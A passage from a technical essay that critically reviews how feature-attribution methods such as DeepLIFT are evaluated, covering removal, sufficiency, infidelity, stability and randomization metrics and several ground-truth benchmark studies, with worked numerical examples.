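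Studies often report results for "DeepLIFT" without saying which rule they used. If the researchers used Captum's documented version, they tested Rescale. Their results apply equally to RevealCancel only if no activation receives both positive and negative changes, which is rare in a trained network with weights of both signs.

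## What do tests of faithfulness and stability measure?

A trained network doesn't come with correct attributions to compare against, so researchers check something that should be true if the scores are right, such as whether replacing the highest-scored features changes the output a lot. Every such test assumes something about what a score means, and that assumption can determine which method performs best.

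### Removing features in order of score

A removal test deletes features in order of attribution and records the change in output. Deleting a feature means overwriting it with a fill value, such as zero, an average color or noise. Let $x^{(k)}$ be the input after the $k$ highest-scored of its $d$ features have given way to the fill. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, define the deletion score as the area under the resulting curve:

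$$\text{Deletion}=\sum_{k=1}^{d} f\big(x^{(k)}\big).$$

A low score is good, because it means that the output fell early. Insertion starts from an input that consists entirely of fill and restores the highest-scored features first. If $\bar x^{(k)}$ contains the original values of only the top $k$ features,

$$\text{Insertion}=\sum_{k=1}^{d} f\big(\bar x^{(k)}\big),$$

and a high score is good. AOPC, the area over the perturbation curve, is the average change in output over $K$ removal steps:

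$$\text{AOPC}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[f(x)-f\big(x^{(k)}\big)\big].$$

High values are good here too. When $K=d$ and the fill is the same, AOPC equals $f(x)-\text{Deletion}/d$, so the two measures rank methods identically.

Suppose the alarm network also receives the room temperature, which doesn't affect its output. DeepLIFT scores the two detectors and the temperature ½, ½ and 0. Zeroing them in that order gives outputs of 1, 0 and 0, which sum to a deletion score of 1. Gradient × input scores all three inputs 0, so the order is random. The alarm stops only once both detectors are at zero, which happens by the second step in a third of the possible orders, so the expected deletion score is $1+\tfrac23+0=\tfrac53$. DeepLIFT's lower score is better, and it reflects a real advantage, since DeepLIFT separated the detectors from the temperature.

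A good deletion, insertion or AOPC result shows that a method ranked influential features near the top, but these tests don't measure the size of the attributions. Attributions of 0.9, 0.1 and 0 would get the same result as any others that rank the features in the same order.

### Removing words from a text

For text, researchers often remove a whole group of top-scored tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. Comprehensiveness measures how far the prediction falls without the group, and sufficiency measures how well the prediction holds up on the group alone. Let $p(\cdot)$ be the probability of the class that the model originally predicted, $X$ the full text, $R$ the group and $X\setminus R$ the rest. The normalized versions in Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, simplify to

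$$\text{NC}=\frac{\max\big(0,\,p(X)-p(X\setminus R)\big)}{D},\qquad \text{NS}=1-\frac{\max\big(0,\,p(X)-p(R)\big)}{D},$$

where $D$ is the fall in probability on an all-zero input. High values are good for both. Zhao and Aletras average each one over groups that make up 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the text, and they call this average AOPC as well.

When features are redundant, the same feature can score high on sufficiency and low on comprehensiveness. For example, if two smoke detectors have both been triggered and either can keep the alarm on by itself, each is fully sufficient but has a comprehensiveness of 0, because the alarm stays on when that detector is removed.

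Both measures treat every token in the group alike, whatever its score. Zhao and Aletras therefore proposed soft versions. A token enters the model as a vector $x_i$, and they randomly zero some of its elements, depending on the token's score $a_i$ between 0 and 1:

$$x'_i=x_i\odot e_i,\qquad e_i\sim\begin{cases}\text{Bernoulli}(a_i)&\text{for soft sufficiency,}\\ \text{Bernoulli}(1-a_i)&\text{for soft comprehensiveness.}\end{cases}$$

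Here $\odot$ denotes element-by-element multiplication. Soft sufficiency keeps most of a high-scored token, and soft comprehensiveness erases most of it. The formulas for NS and NC then apply to the altered text. A good result depends on the scores of all the tokens, and there is no group size to choose.

Zhao and Aletras checked their metrics by counting how often each one gave a real attribution a better score than a random one. Soft comprehensiveness did so in 52.9% of comparisons, against 39.4% for ordinary comprehensiveness. Soft sufficiency did so in 46.2%, against 34.9% for ordinary sufficiency. The soft versions did better, but even the best of the four was only slightly above the 50% expected by chance. Zhao and Aletras also describe DeepLIFT as the most faithful method under soft comprehensiveness because its figure was the highest, at 56.1%. That figure measures how often DeepLIFT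 scored better than a random attribution, not how faithful it was.

The soft metrics are also biased by the size of a method's scores. Halving all the scores leaves their order unchanged but halves the amount of text kept in the sufficiency test. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, measured this effect on film reviews with the language model Llama, using a variant that zeroes whole tokens. Random scores kept an average of 80 words, compared with 20 for DeepLIFT's, and got the better soft sufficiency (0.132 against 0.087).

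Their repair raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that each method keeps the same expected share $\pi$ of the text:

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}a_i^{\alpha}=\pi,$$

where $m$ is the number of tokens. If two words score 0.64 and 0.16, the average is 0.4. To compare methods at $\pi=0.6$, one takes square roots, which gives 0.8 and 0.4. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and compute the area under the curve.

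With this correction, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency on both language models, but they still beat at least two real methods on comprehensiveness on each model. Huang and Chan found that real attributions outperformed random ones only when $\pi$ was above about 0.5. They could not tell whether the methods misorder the most important words or the models need more context to do the task.

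### One detector or both?

Infidelity treats an attribution as a forecast. If $I$ is a random change subtracted from the input and $m_i$ is the score of feature $i$ per unit of change (for DeepLIFT, its multiplier), then

$$\text{Infidelity}=\mathbb E_I\Big[\Big(\sum_i I_i\,m_i-\big[f(x)-f(x-I)\big]\Big)^2\Big].$$

When $I$ resets a set of features to the reference, the sum inside is the total of their scores. A low value means the scores accurately predict the change in output for the kind of perturbation the researcher chose. Ancona and colleagues' Sensitivity-$n$ test also compares summed scores with changes in output, but it uses a correlation, which is unaffected by errors of scale.

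In the alarm network, the choice of change decides the winner.

| Detectors reset to 0 | Change in output | Squared error, DeepLIFT (½, ½) | Squared error, gradient × input (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | ¼ | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the test resets one detector at a time, DeepLIFT's scores look wrong and gradient × input's scores of zero look perfect, but if it resets both, DeepLIFT's scores are exactly right and the zeros miss the whole effect. When a share $p$ of the trials reset both detectors and the rest reset one, infidelity is $(1-p)/4$ for DeepLIFT and $p$ for gradient × input, so DeepLIFT has the lower infidelity whenever $p$ exceeds one fifth.

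The best possible scores also depend on $p$. For two equal scores $a$, the expected error $(1-p)a^2+p(2a-1)^2$ is smallest at $a=2p/(1+3p)$. If the three possible resets are equally likely, $p=⅓$ and the best scores are ⅓ each. These add up to ⅔, but summation-to-delta requires a total of 1, so a method that satisfies it can't produce them.

Both tests are valid. Resetting one detector shows whether the alarm would still sound if that detector broke. DeepLIFT explains the difference in the alarm's output between both detectors at 1 and both at 0, which only resetting them together recreates. A study that removes features one at a time therefore puts DeepLIFT at a disadvantage wherever features can substitute for one another.

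### Data with a known answer

A ground-truth test avoids removal by using data for which researchers know the set $G$ of features that matter. Precision is the share of the $K$ top-scored features that belong to $G$, and relevance mass accuracy is the share of the total positive score that falls on $G$:

$$\text{Precision}_K=\frac{|\text{top}_K\cap G|}{K},\qquad \text{Mass accuracy}=\frac{\sum_{i\in G}\max(0,\phi_i)}{\sum_{i}\max(0,\phi_i)}.$$

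If a method gives three features scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and only the first two matter, precision at $K=2$ is 1 and mass accuracy is 0.8. High precision shows that the method ranks the right features first, and high mass accuracy shows that it also assigns little of the total score to the others.

The known answer has to describe the same quantity that the method estimates. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for models of tabular data, treated the coefficients of a logistic regression as the correct attributions for that model. On a credit dataset, plain gradients agreed perfectly with the coefficients, scoring 1.000, while gradient × input scored 0.205 and random attributions scored 0.149.

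For a logistic regression, though, the gradient equals the coefficients times a common factor, so it was certain to score highest. Gradient × input measures contributions, which gave the opposite ranking from the coefficients in the example of the two investments. Agarwal and colleagues did not test DeepLIFT, but with a zero reference it would rank the features of a logistic regression exactly as gradient × input does. Integrated gradients also scored 1.000, which suggests that the benchmark's version doesn't multiply by the change in the input.

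Another problem with planted answers is that the network may not use the planted features. Agarwal and colleagues imagine labels that depend on features A and B, with C and D closely correlated with them. A network could be accurate while using only C and D, and an attribution that correctly credited C and D would then fail the test.

To prevent this, they generate data in well-separated clusters, with independent features inside each cluster and a known set of influential features for each. They prove that the most accurate possible model must rely on the features in that set. The proof does not establish their broader claim that any accurate model will do so, because a trained network is rarely the most accurate possible. Features that reveal which cluster an input belongs to may also affect the output without being in the known set. A method with a reference outside the cluster could correctly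 credit those features and receive a lower score for it.

When people draw the set $G$ by hand, the same formulas measure plausibility, or agreement with human annotations, which Huang and Chan distinguish from faithfulness. Picard and colleagues discuss a network that recognizes huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful attribution would highlight the snow, so its mass accuracy against an outline of the dog would be close to zero. Lundberg and Lee's survey about dividing earnings also measured plausibility. A low score against human annotations may mean that the attribution is bad or that the network is, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

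### What should replace a removed feature?

One weakness of removal tests comes from the values used to replace the removed pixels. A photograph with a thousand black pixels scattered over it is unlike anything in the training data. If the output falls, the network may have lost information it needed, or it may only be reacting to an unfamiliar kind of image.

Picard and colleagues tested ResNet50, a common image classifier, with 11 kinds of fill. At each step, they measured the distance from the altered image to the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. Fills that removed more information moved the image further from the training data. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike the training data, whereas most of the deletion score came from images close to it. The network even assigned confident classes to images made entirely of fill.

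Researchers have proposed several repairs:

- **Retraining.** In a test called ROAR (remove and retrain), researchers overwrite the top-scored features throughout the training data and train a new network on the result. The altered images are then no longer strange to it. But if two smoke detectors always agree, a new network trained without one of them will learn to use the other and lose no accuracy, even though the original network used both. The test therefore measures what a new network can learn from the remaining features. It also needs a training run for every method and removal level.
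- **Better infilling.** *Smaller is Better* (2025), a study of AI systems in vehicles, uses ROAD (remove and debias), which fills removed pixels by noisy linear imputation, that is, with estimates from their neighbors plus noise. It then tracks accuracy as more top-scored features disappear, without retraining. The study credits ROAD with avoiding distribution shift, but Picard and colleagues argue that a fill derived from the image itself leaves information behind. An image generator asked to fill in the husky's snow would paint more snow.
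- **A fill made for the network.** Picard and colleagues optimize an image until the activations just before the network's last layer are close to zero, so that it carries as little information as possible for that network. It removed information while staying closer to the training data than the standard fills did. The optimization has no guarantee of finding the best such image, and it must start afresh for each network.

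The other weakness is that a fill can suit some methods better than others. In a linear model with weights $w_i$, overwriting feature $i$ with the value $b_i$ lowers the output by

$$w_i(x_i-b_i).$$

This is the score that DeepLIFT and integrated gradients give the feature when $b$ is their reference. Both methods therefore rank features in the best possible order for removal, whatever the model's weights. Picard and colleagues prove this when removed features are set to zero, and they list gradient × input, integrated gradients and occlusion among the optimal methods. They don't mention DeepLIFT, but their proof covers every method that ranks features by $w_ix_i$, as DeepLIFT does in a linear model with a zero reference.

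Adding noise favors saliency instead. If each feature in a set $S$ receives independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and spread $\sigma$, the expected size of the change in output is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i\in S}w_i^2},$$

where $\pi$ is now the circle constant. The feature values have dropped out, so the best order goes by the size of the weights, which is saliency's order. In the investment example, contribution scores win if the test sets the investments to zero. If both investments instead vary by 100 dollars, the prediction moves by 105 for the larger one and by 1,000 for the smaller one, and saliency wins.

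Picard and colleagues prove a similar result for noise drawn evenly between 0 and 1. They conclude that starting with the largest weights minimizes the deletion score. But such noise raises the output on average when a weight is positive, so that order maximizes the score. The best order still depends only on the weights.

Agarwal and colleagues' main removal test adds a little Gaussian noise to the top features and records the average change in the prediction, with larger changes counting as better. On the credit dataset, plain gradients scored 0.076, gradient × input 0.046 and random attributions 0.039. The formula is expected to produce this ranking when the model is nearly linear, so the result is weak evidence that contribution scores such as gradient × input are unfaithful.

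One proposed fix is to subtract the deletion score from the insertion score so that the effects of the fill, the values that replace removed inputs, might cancel. When Picard and colleagues tried this with 12 attribution methods and 10 fills, the ranking of methods still depended on the fill. Their optimized fill image doesn't remove the bias either, because in a linear model any fixed fill favors the methods that use it as their reference. A study can limit the problem by giving every method the same reference and repeating the test with fills that none of them uses. If DeepLIFT scores best only when the fill is its own reference, that match may explain the result.

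### Stability under small changes

Max-sensitivity is the largest change in the scores when the input moves by at most a small distance $r$:

$$\text{Max-sensitivity}=\max_{\|\delta\|\le r}\big\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x)\big\|.$$

A low value means that no nearby input gets very different scores. The value depends on the units of the scores, so a method that outputs small numbers has an advantage. Relative input stability, one of the measures in OpenXAI, corrects for this by dividing the relative change in the scores by the relative change in the input:

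$$\text{RIS}=\max_{x'}\;\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|\,/\,\|\phi(x)\|}{\|x-x'\|\,/\,\|x\|}.$$

Here $x'$ ranges over nearby inputs with the same predicted class. If the input changes by 1% and the scores change by 5%, the ratio is 5. Two related measures divide instead by the change in the network's hidden layer or in its output probabilities. The output version can become very large when the scores change but the output doesn't.

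Relative stability also penalizes methods that rely on random samples. These methods' scores vary even when the input stays the same, so the ratio grows without limit as $x'$ approaches $x$. This may be why SHAP and LIME came close to random scores in Agarwal and colleagues' results. On synthetic data, SHAP's value was 9.35 and LIME's was 9.10 on a log scale, compared with 11.58 for random scores and 1.17 for integrated gradients.

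A more basic problem is that a constant attribution is perfectly stable but useless. Around the input $(1,1)$, gradient × input assigns both smoke detectors zero, so its max-sensitivity over a small neighborhood is 0, the best possible value. DeepLIFT's scores change from ½ and ½ to 0.45 and 0.55 if the readings change to 0.9 and 1.1. Low sensitivity is therefore useful only in a method that has also passed a faithfulness test.

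Instability can also be misleading, because an attribution ought to change when a small change to an image turns the prediction from "cat" to "dog". *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, 2026) introduced a benchmark that first discards every pair of images whose top predicted class differs. The paper lists OpenXAI among the benchmarks without this condition, although OpenXAI's formulas include it. The new benchmark adds changes that occur in ordinary use: a 15-degree rotation, a 20-pixel shift, brighter exposure, noise and JPEG compression.

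For each remaining pair, the benchmark averages three measures of how similar the two attribution maps are:

$$\text{Stability}=\tfrac13\Big(\text{SSIM}+\tfrac{\rho+1}{2}+J\Big).$$

SSIM compares the local structure of the maps, $\rho$ is the correlation between their rankings, and $J$ is the number of positions in both maps' top 100 values divided by the number in either. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar tested integrated gradients, LIME, GradientSHAP (which averages gradients at random points between references and the input) and Grad-CAM (which produces a coarse heatmap from a late layer of the network). They did not test DeepLIFT. The averages on ImageNet photographs were as follows.

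| Method | SSIM | Rescaled rank correlation | Top-100 overlap | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.966 | 0.314 | 0.722 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.706 | 0.603 | 0.060 | 0.457 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.681 | 0.570 | 0.037 | 0.429 |
| LIME | 0.342 | 0.582 | 0.072 | 0.332 |

The rescaling makes the rankings look more stable than they are. Unrelated rankings score 0.5 rather than 0, and the 0.603 for integrated gradients corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.21.

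Grad-CAM's lead partly reflects its low resolution. It often enlarges a 7 × 7 map to 224 × 224 pixels, so small shifts hardly alter it. The benchmark also compares maps pixel by pixel after a rotation, apparently without realigning them. An attribution that correctly moved with the object would therefore score lower.

The filter discards a large share of the pairs. On two of the three datasets, fewer than 1% of pairs passed it after the shift, the brighter exposure or the compression, which leaves mainly rotation and noise to compare. The reported pass rates also conflict. They average about 13% when grouped by type of change and 35% when grouped by dataset, though both groupings cover the same conditions. The ranking of the methods is more trustworthy than the exact figures because it was the same on all three datasets.

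Keeping the same top class is also a loose condition, since a network's confidence in "cat" could fall from 99% to 51% and the pair would still count. DeepLIFT's scores have to change when the output does, because of summation-to-delta. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest limiting the change in confidence as a next step. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) argues more broadly that a stability metric should separate the faults of an attribution method from those of the network it explains. None of this prevents a constant attribution, which gives the same map for every image, from getting a perfect score of 1 on the benchmark.

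### Randomizing the network

The randomization test does catch a fixed map. Researchers replace the network's trained weights with random ones, often one layer at a time, and compare the attributions before and after:

$$\text{Similarity}=\text{sim}\big(\phi(f,x),\,\phi(f_{\text{random}},x)\big),$$

where sim may be a rank correlation or SSIM. In another version, they train a second network on shuffled labels, from which it can't learn anything true about the classes. Low similarity is good in both versions. High similarity suggests that the method mostly redraws the input, as an edge detector would, and reveals little about what the network learned.

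Passing a randomization test shows only that a method's scores change when the model's weights or the training labels are randomized. A method that drew its scores at random would also pass, because its maps would differ before and after randomization.

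## Does DeepLIFT find inputs known to matter?

Five studies from 2017 to 2023 tested DeepLIFT or DeepSHAP on data in which the important inputs were known, and their results varied widely. DeepLIFT was the best of twelve methods at finding when a signal occurred in simulated brain recordings, but on one set of simulated images it did worse than a filter that only detects edges. Much of the difference comes from how the researchers defined a correct answer.

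### Two motifs in simulated DNA

Proteins that regulate genes bind to short patterns in DNA called motifs. In 2017, Shrikumar and colleagues planted the motifs of two such proteins, GATA1 and TAL1, in random sequences of 200 letters. A quarter of the sequences contained both motifs, a quarter only GATA1, a quarter only TAL1 and a quarter neither. A motif could occur up to three times, at random positions.

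One network learned three yes-or-no tasks: whether a sequence contained GATA1, whether it contained TAL1, and whether it contained both. It had two convolutional layers, a layer that averages over positions and one fully connected layer. The study compared DeepLIFT with integrated gradients, gradient × input and guided backpropagation × input. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but drops negative values at each ReLU during the backward pass. All the methods used the background frequencies of the four letters as their reference, so a difference in reference can't explain the results.

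For each test sequence, Shrikumar and colleagues picked the five stretches that best matched each motif and added up the attribution scores inside each stretch. A good method should credit the TAL1 motif in the TAL1 task but not in the GATA1 task, and should credit both motifs in the joint task. It should also give closer matches higher scores.

Guided backpropagation × input wrongly credited TAL1 in the GATA1 task. Its scores, like those of gradient × input, also jumped suddenly at a certain strength of match and then hardly rose further. Gradient × input shows the same jump at a ReLU's threshold. Both methods could therefore give too high a score to a weak match, such as a chance CAGTTG where the TAL1 motif has CAGATG. The scores from DeepLIFT and IG rose more gradually.

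On the joint task, which was harder, IG, gradient × input and DeepLIFT-Rescale sometimes gave a strong TAL1 match a total score of zero or less, even though the sequence contained both motifs. Using the RevealCancel rule on the fully connected layer corrected this. The reason may be that detecting both motifs is like taking the minimum of two signals, since neither motif is enough alone. For $\min(5,3)$, the three methods that missed TAL1 give all the credit to the smaller input, whereas RevealCancel splits it between the two. Those three methods can therefore give no credit to the motif with the stronger signal.

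DeepLIFT's scores were cleanest with RevealCancel on the fully connected layer and Rescale on the convolutional layers. Shrikumar and colleagues think the convolutional units act as motif detectors, so Rescale helps there by leaving out noise that reaches inactive units. This combination may not suit other networks, since Rescale did worse on handwritten digits.

The simulation supports RevealCancel for tasks where features must occur together. It gives little reason to prefer DeepLIFT-Rescale to IG, because both missed the same motif.

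### Timing, frequency and location in simulated EEG

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. In *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG*, Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal (2023) reviewed 33 papers that explained EEG networks and found that plain saliency was the most common method. They then built simulated recordings to test which methods are trustworthy.

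They used a model of the head to calculate what 62 electrodes would pick up from a source at a chosen place in the brain, and they added noise from other sources. Each recording lasted one second and had 250 time points. They set three tasks:

- **Timing.** The network sorted brief deflections into four classes, with 10,000 examples of each. The deflections peaked at about 60, 500 or 900 milliseconds. Two classes shared the 500-millisecond peak but came from different parts of the brain.
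- **Frequency.** The network identified which of four frequency bands, from 3 to 58 Hz, contained a burst of oscillation.
- **Location.** The network decided whether a signal came from the left or the right hemisphere.

A separate convolutional network with ReLU units learned each task at each of five noise levels. With the least noise, the networks were 98.0% to 99.5% accurate. With the most noise, accuracy fell to 71.7% for location (chance is 50%), 73.7% for timing (chance is 25%) and 42.0% for frequency (chance is 25%). At that level the networks often miss the signal, so a poor attribution may come from the network rather than the attribution method.

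Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal measured how well the attributions identified the planted signal's timing and frequency with relevance mass accuracy, the share of the total score that falls on that signal. For location, they used the cosine similarity between the attributions and the true pattern across the scalp, because a signal from one source in the brain reaches every electrode to some degree.

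| Task | Most accurate | Least accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | DeepLIFT, closely followed by LRP and gradient × input | Grad-CAM++, then Grad-CAM and ScoreCAM |
| Frequency | DeepLIFT, closely followed by LRP, gradient × input and several others | ScoreCAM and Grad-CAM++, then Grad-CAM and LayerCAM |
| Location | Grad-CAM and ScoreCAM | Guided backpropagation, deconvolution and Guided Grad-CAM |

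The CAM methods build a map from the network's convolutional layers. Grad-CAM uses the last of these layers, where pooling has blurred the timing, so it did badly on timing and well on location. But its accuracy on location dropped faster in heavy noise than that of other methods.

The researchers then repeated the attributions after randomizing the network's weights and, separately, after randomizing the training labels. They compared the maps before and after using correlation and SSIM. The maps from DeepLIFT, LRP, gradient × input and Grad-CAM changed most on all three tasks, which made these methods the most robust. The maps from saliency, FullGrad (which adds up gradients from the whole network) and Grad-CAM++ stayed much the same. Saliency had located the planted signal quite well in some tasks, but its maps looked similar whether or not the network had learned anything. Of the five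 methods that located the signal better than DeepLIFT, only Grad-CAM also passed the randomization checks.

Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal concluded that DeepLIFT was consistently accurate and robust, and they recommended it or LRP for general use. They tested twelve methods, but not IG, LIME or any version of SHAP, so the study can't show that DeepLIFT beats those. (One figure caption expands "I×G" as "integrated gradient", but the paper's formula is gradient × input.) Ancona and colleagues found that IG and DeepLIFT-Rescale usually give similar attributions, so IG might well have tied for first place.

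The researchers suggest that DeepLIFT did best because it avoids the zero gradients of saturated units, but this can explain only a small part of its lead over most other methods. Gradient × input has this saturation problem, and LRP's ε rule gives the same scores as gradient × input in a ReLU network, yet both finished just behind DeepLIFT. All three methods keep the sign of the gradient and multiply by the input, which probably mattered more.

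The frequency result is also weak evidence. The planted answer in that test marks when the burst happened, not which frequency the network used. Each burst lasted 400 to 600 milliseconds of a one-second recording, so a map that spread its score evenly over the whole recording would have a mass accuracy of about 0.5. The researchers counted anything above 0.55 as sensitive. The timing test is much more demanding because its deflections lasted only 50 to 100 milliseconds.

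### When the reference matches the background

A blank background can make a method look accurate. If the reference is black and the irrelevant part of the image is also black, DeepLIFT can't mistakenly assign any attribution to that part.

*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2022) used a benchmark for geoscience with images of circular and square frames. Each image was 65 by 65 pixels, with a value of 1 in the frames and 0 in the background. A convolutional network classified the images by which shape covered more area. It was trained on 450,000 images and was slightly more than 99% accurate on 50,000 others. For the answer "square", each pixel in a square frame should get a positive attribution, each pixel in a circular frame should get a negative attribution of the same size, and the background should get zero.

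The correlations with the planted answer in their example images were roughly as follows.

| Method | Correlation |
|---|---|
| LRP, composite rule | 0.8–0.9 |
| LRP, composite rule with even spreading in the lowest layers | 0.7 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.5–0.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5–0.6 |
| Gradient × input | 0.5–0.6 |
| PatternAttribution | 0.4 |
| LRP, positive contributions only | 0.1–0.2 |

DeepSHAP mostly got the signs right, but its scores were noisy within each frame. Mamalakis and colleagues attribute this kind of noise to gradient shattering, in which the gradients of deep networks vary almost randomly from one pixel to the next. Composite LRP reduces it by using only positive contributions in the convolutional layers and both positive and negative ones in the fully connected layers. PatternAttribution, which is designed to separate the signal in the input from distracting variation,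 often gave both shapes the same sign.

Composite LRP's lead may be smaller than it appears. The planted answer describes the rule behind the labels, which treats every pixel in a frame alike. A trained network may treat those pixels differently, especially if it has max-pooling layers, which pass on only the largest of several neighboring values. Some of the unevenness in DeepSHAP's scores may therefore reflect how the network works, and a method that smooths its scores would match the planted answer better even where the network is uneven. The network's high accuracy limits this problem but doesn't remove it.

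Mamalakis and colleagues then tested what happens when the background no longer equals zero. They subtracted 1 from every pixel, so the frames became 0 and the background became −1. To keep the predictions the same, they changed each bias $b$ in the first layer to $b+\sum_i w_i$, which cancels the shift:

$$\sum_i w_i(x_i-1)+b+\sum_i w_i=\sum_i w_ix_i+b.$$

The network's output did not change for any image, but gradient × input and IG now assigned zero attribution to the inside of the frames, because those pixels had the value 0. DeepSHAP's scores stayed similar because it takes its reference from the training data, which had shifted too.

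This advantage comes from the reference, and DeepLIFT with a reference of zero would also give the frames no credit. With a reference of −1, both DeepLIFT and IG would give the same scores as before the shift, because all the differences from the reference would be the same. A geoscientist who converts temperatures from kelvins to degrees Celsius has to convert the reference as well.

DeepSHAP also had an advantage, though a less certain one, in a test on simulated climate data. Mamalakis and colleagues trained a deeper network to count atmospheric rivers, long narrow bands of water vapor. The maps from IG and gradient × input were too noisy to interpret, while DeepSHAP and composite LRP highlighted winds near the rivers that experts had marked. But no one knows which inputs the network should have used, and it was only 62% accurate, so the clearer maps aren't necessarily more faithful.

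### A network with weights set by hand

A trained network may ignore some of the evidence that researchers plant. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *AttributionLab* with two images, one per class, each containing an object in the center and another near the edge. The network classified both images correctly, and still did when shown only the edge objects. When shown only the central objects, it was right half the time, no better than guessing. An attribution that credited the central objects would have matched the planted evidence but been wrong about what the network used.

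To avoid this, Zhang and colleagues set every weight by hand. One of their networks counts the white pixels in a black-and-white image and returns the remainder after dividing by 30, so 100 white pixels give an output of 10. Only the white pixels matter, and they all matter equally. With a black reference, DeepSHAP, IG and LRP were all close to perfect on nearly every image.

That result is not very impressive, because the planted answer (1 for each white pixel and 0 for each black one) is identical to the image. Returning the image itself as the attribution would score perfectly. DeepSHAP and IG can't credit a black pixel when the reference is black, and LRP can't because a black pixel's value is zero. Guided backpropagation doesn't multiply by the input, and it wrongly credited black pixels inside the white patches.

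A second network, which identified the color with the most pixels in an image, was a better test. Each image contained four patches of different colors on a dark grey background (RGB 20, 20, 20). The network counted the pixels of each color exactly and turned the counts into probabilities with a softmax. Pixels of the winning color therefore increased the probability of the answer, pixels of the other three colors decreased it, and background pixels had no effect.

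Zhang and colleagues combined precision (the share of the scores that falls on relevant pixels) and recall (how fully the scores cover those pixels) into an F1 score, their harmonic mean. A method passed if its F1 was at least 0.5. DeepSHAP passed when the researchers ignored the sign of its scores. It failed when they checked positive and negative pixels separately, because it often gave negative scores to pixels that counted for the answer and positive scores to pixels that counted against it.

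They concluded that DeepSHAP can identify relevant features but is poor at showing the direction of their effect. That conclusion is hard to generalize because they explained the softmax probability rather than the logit that Shrikumar and colleagues recommend, and they used a black reference instead of the true background color.

Black and (20, 20, 20) look almost the same to a person, but this network responds to them differently. Zhang and colleagues had given it extra units that respond to any unfamiliar color, including black, and feed into the counts with random weights, to imitate how trained networks behave on unfamiliar images. Suppose a black pixel adds 3 to the count for red, while a red pixel adds 1. Changing that pixel from black to red then lowers the count by 2, so a negative score is correct relative to a black reference, even though the planted answer is positive.

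This may not be the whole explanation. Background pixels also differ from black, so they should get misleading scores too, as they did with IG, but DeepSHAP gave them few. When the researchers used the true background color with IG and occlusion, both methods went from failing to passing. They did not report the same change for DeepSHAP, so its sign errors could come from the reference, the softmax or the way DeepLIFT handles this unusual network. DeepSHAP's signs were mostly correct in the geoscience benchmark, so the problem isn't universal.

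LIME's result also depended on how it divided the image into patches. LIME failed with one segmentation algorithm, passed with another, and did best with the Segment Anything Model, a large neural network for outlining objects.

### Background that helps the network

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, used busier backgrounds and got much less favorable results. They placed T-shaped and L-shaped Tetris pieces, called tetrominoes, in images of 64 × 64 pixels and created 40,000 images for each combination of task and background. There were four tasks:

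- **Linear.** A T appears near the top left or an L near the bottom right, added to the background.
- **Multiplicative.** The same pieces appear, but they scale the background's pixel values.
- **Moving.** A piece can appear anywhere, turned by any multiple of 90 degrees.
- **XOR.** Both pieces appear, and the class depends on whether both have the same sign (lighter or darker) or opposite signs.

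The background was independent noise, blurred noise or a photograph from ImageNet. Clark and colleagues trained a fully connected network and a convolutional network on each task, and also a logistic regression on the linear task. They adjusted the strength of the pieces until average accuracy was at least 80%.

They tested sixteen attribution methods, including DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP from the Captum library, both with a reference of zero. DeepSHAP with a single reference is the same calculation as DeepLIFT, so their results aren't independent evidence. For comparison, they added four maps that don't use the network: two edge detectors, random numbers and the image itself.

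One of their measures was mass accuracy. Another, based on the earth mover's distance, takes the cost of moving the scores from where they are to where they belong, divided by the greatest distance between two pixels:

$$\text{EMD score}=1-\frac{\text{transport cost}}{\delta_{\max}}.$$

In these images $\delta_{\max}$ is about 89 pixels, so attributions that lie 9 pixels off on average score about 0.9. This measure penalizes a method less than precision does when the method highlights only part of a piece.

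No method was best in every condition. DeepSHAP performed much like two other approximations of Shapley values in most conditions, which puts DeepLIFT in the same group. On the moving task with blurred noise, the Laplace filter, a simple edge detector, beat every attribution method for the fully connected network and nearly all of them for the convolutional network. It also beat nearly all the methods on the XOR task with blurred noise. The networks were between 99.5% and 100% accurate in these conditions, so poor network accuracy doesn't explain the results.

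An edge detector can score highest on such a test because a sharp shape stands out from a blurred background. It would give the same map for an untrained network, so its success shows that a map can find the right object without explaining the network. Attribution methods also did better under plain precision, the share of top-scored pixels that belong to a piece. By that measure, most methods beat the four comparison maps in most conditions.

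Clark and colleagues blame the drop in performance on suppressor variables. A suppressor has no relationship to the class on its own, but it helps the network cancel noise in other features. For example, let $s$ be a signal and $b$ the brightness of the scene. One pixel shows both and another shows only the brightness, so a network can recover the signal by subtraction:

$$x_1=s+b,\qquad x_2=b,\qquad f(x)=x_1-x_2=s.$$

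If $s=2$ and $b=3$, DeepLIFT with a zero reference scores the pixels +5 and −3. These scores describe the network correctly, because setting $x_2$ to zero would change the output from 2 to 5. But Clark and colleagues count a feature as important only if it is statistically related to the class, so they would treat the −3 as an error. Their mass accuracy uses absolute values, so this faithful attribution scores $5/(5+3)=0.625$.

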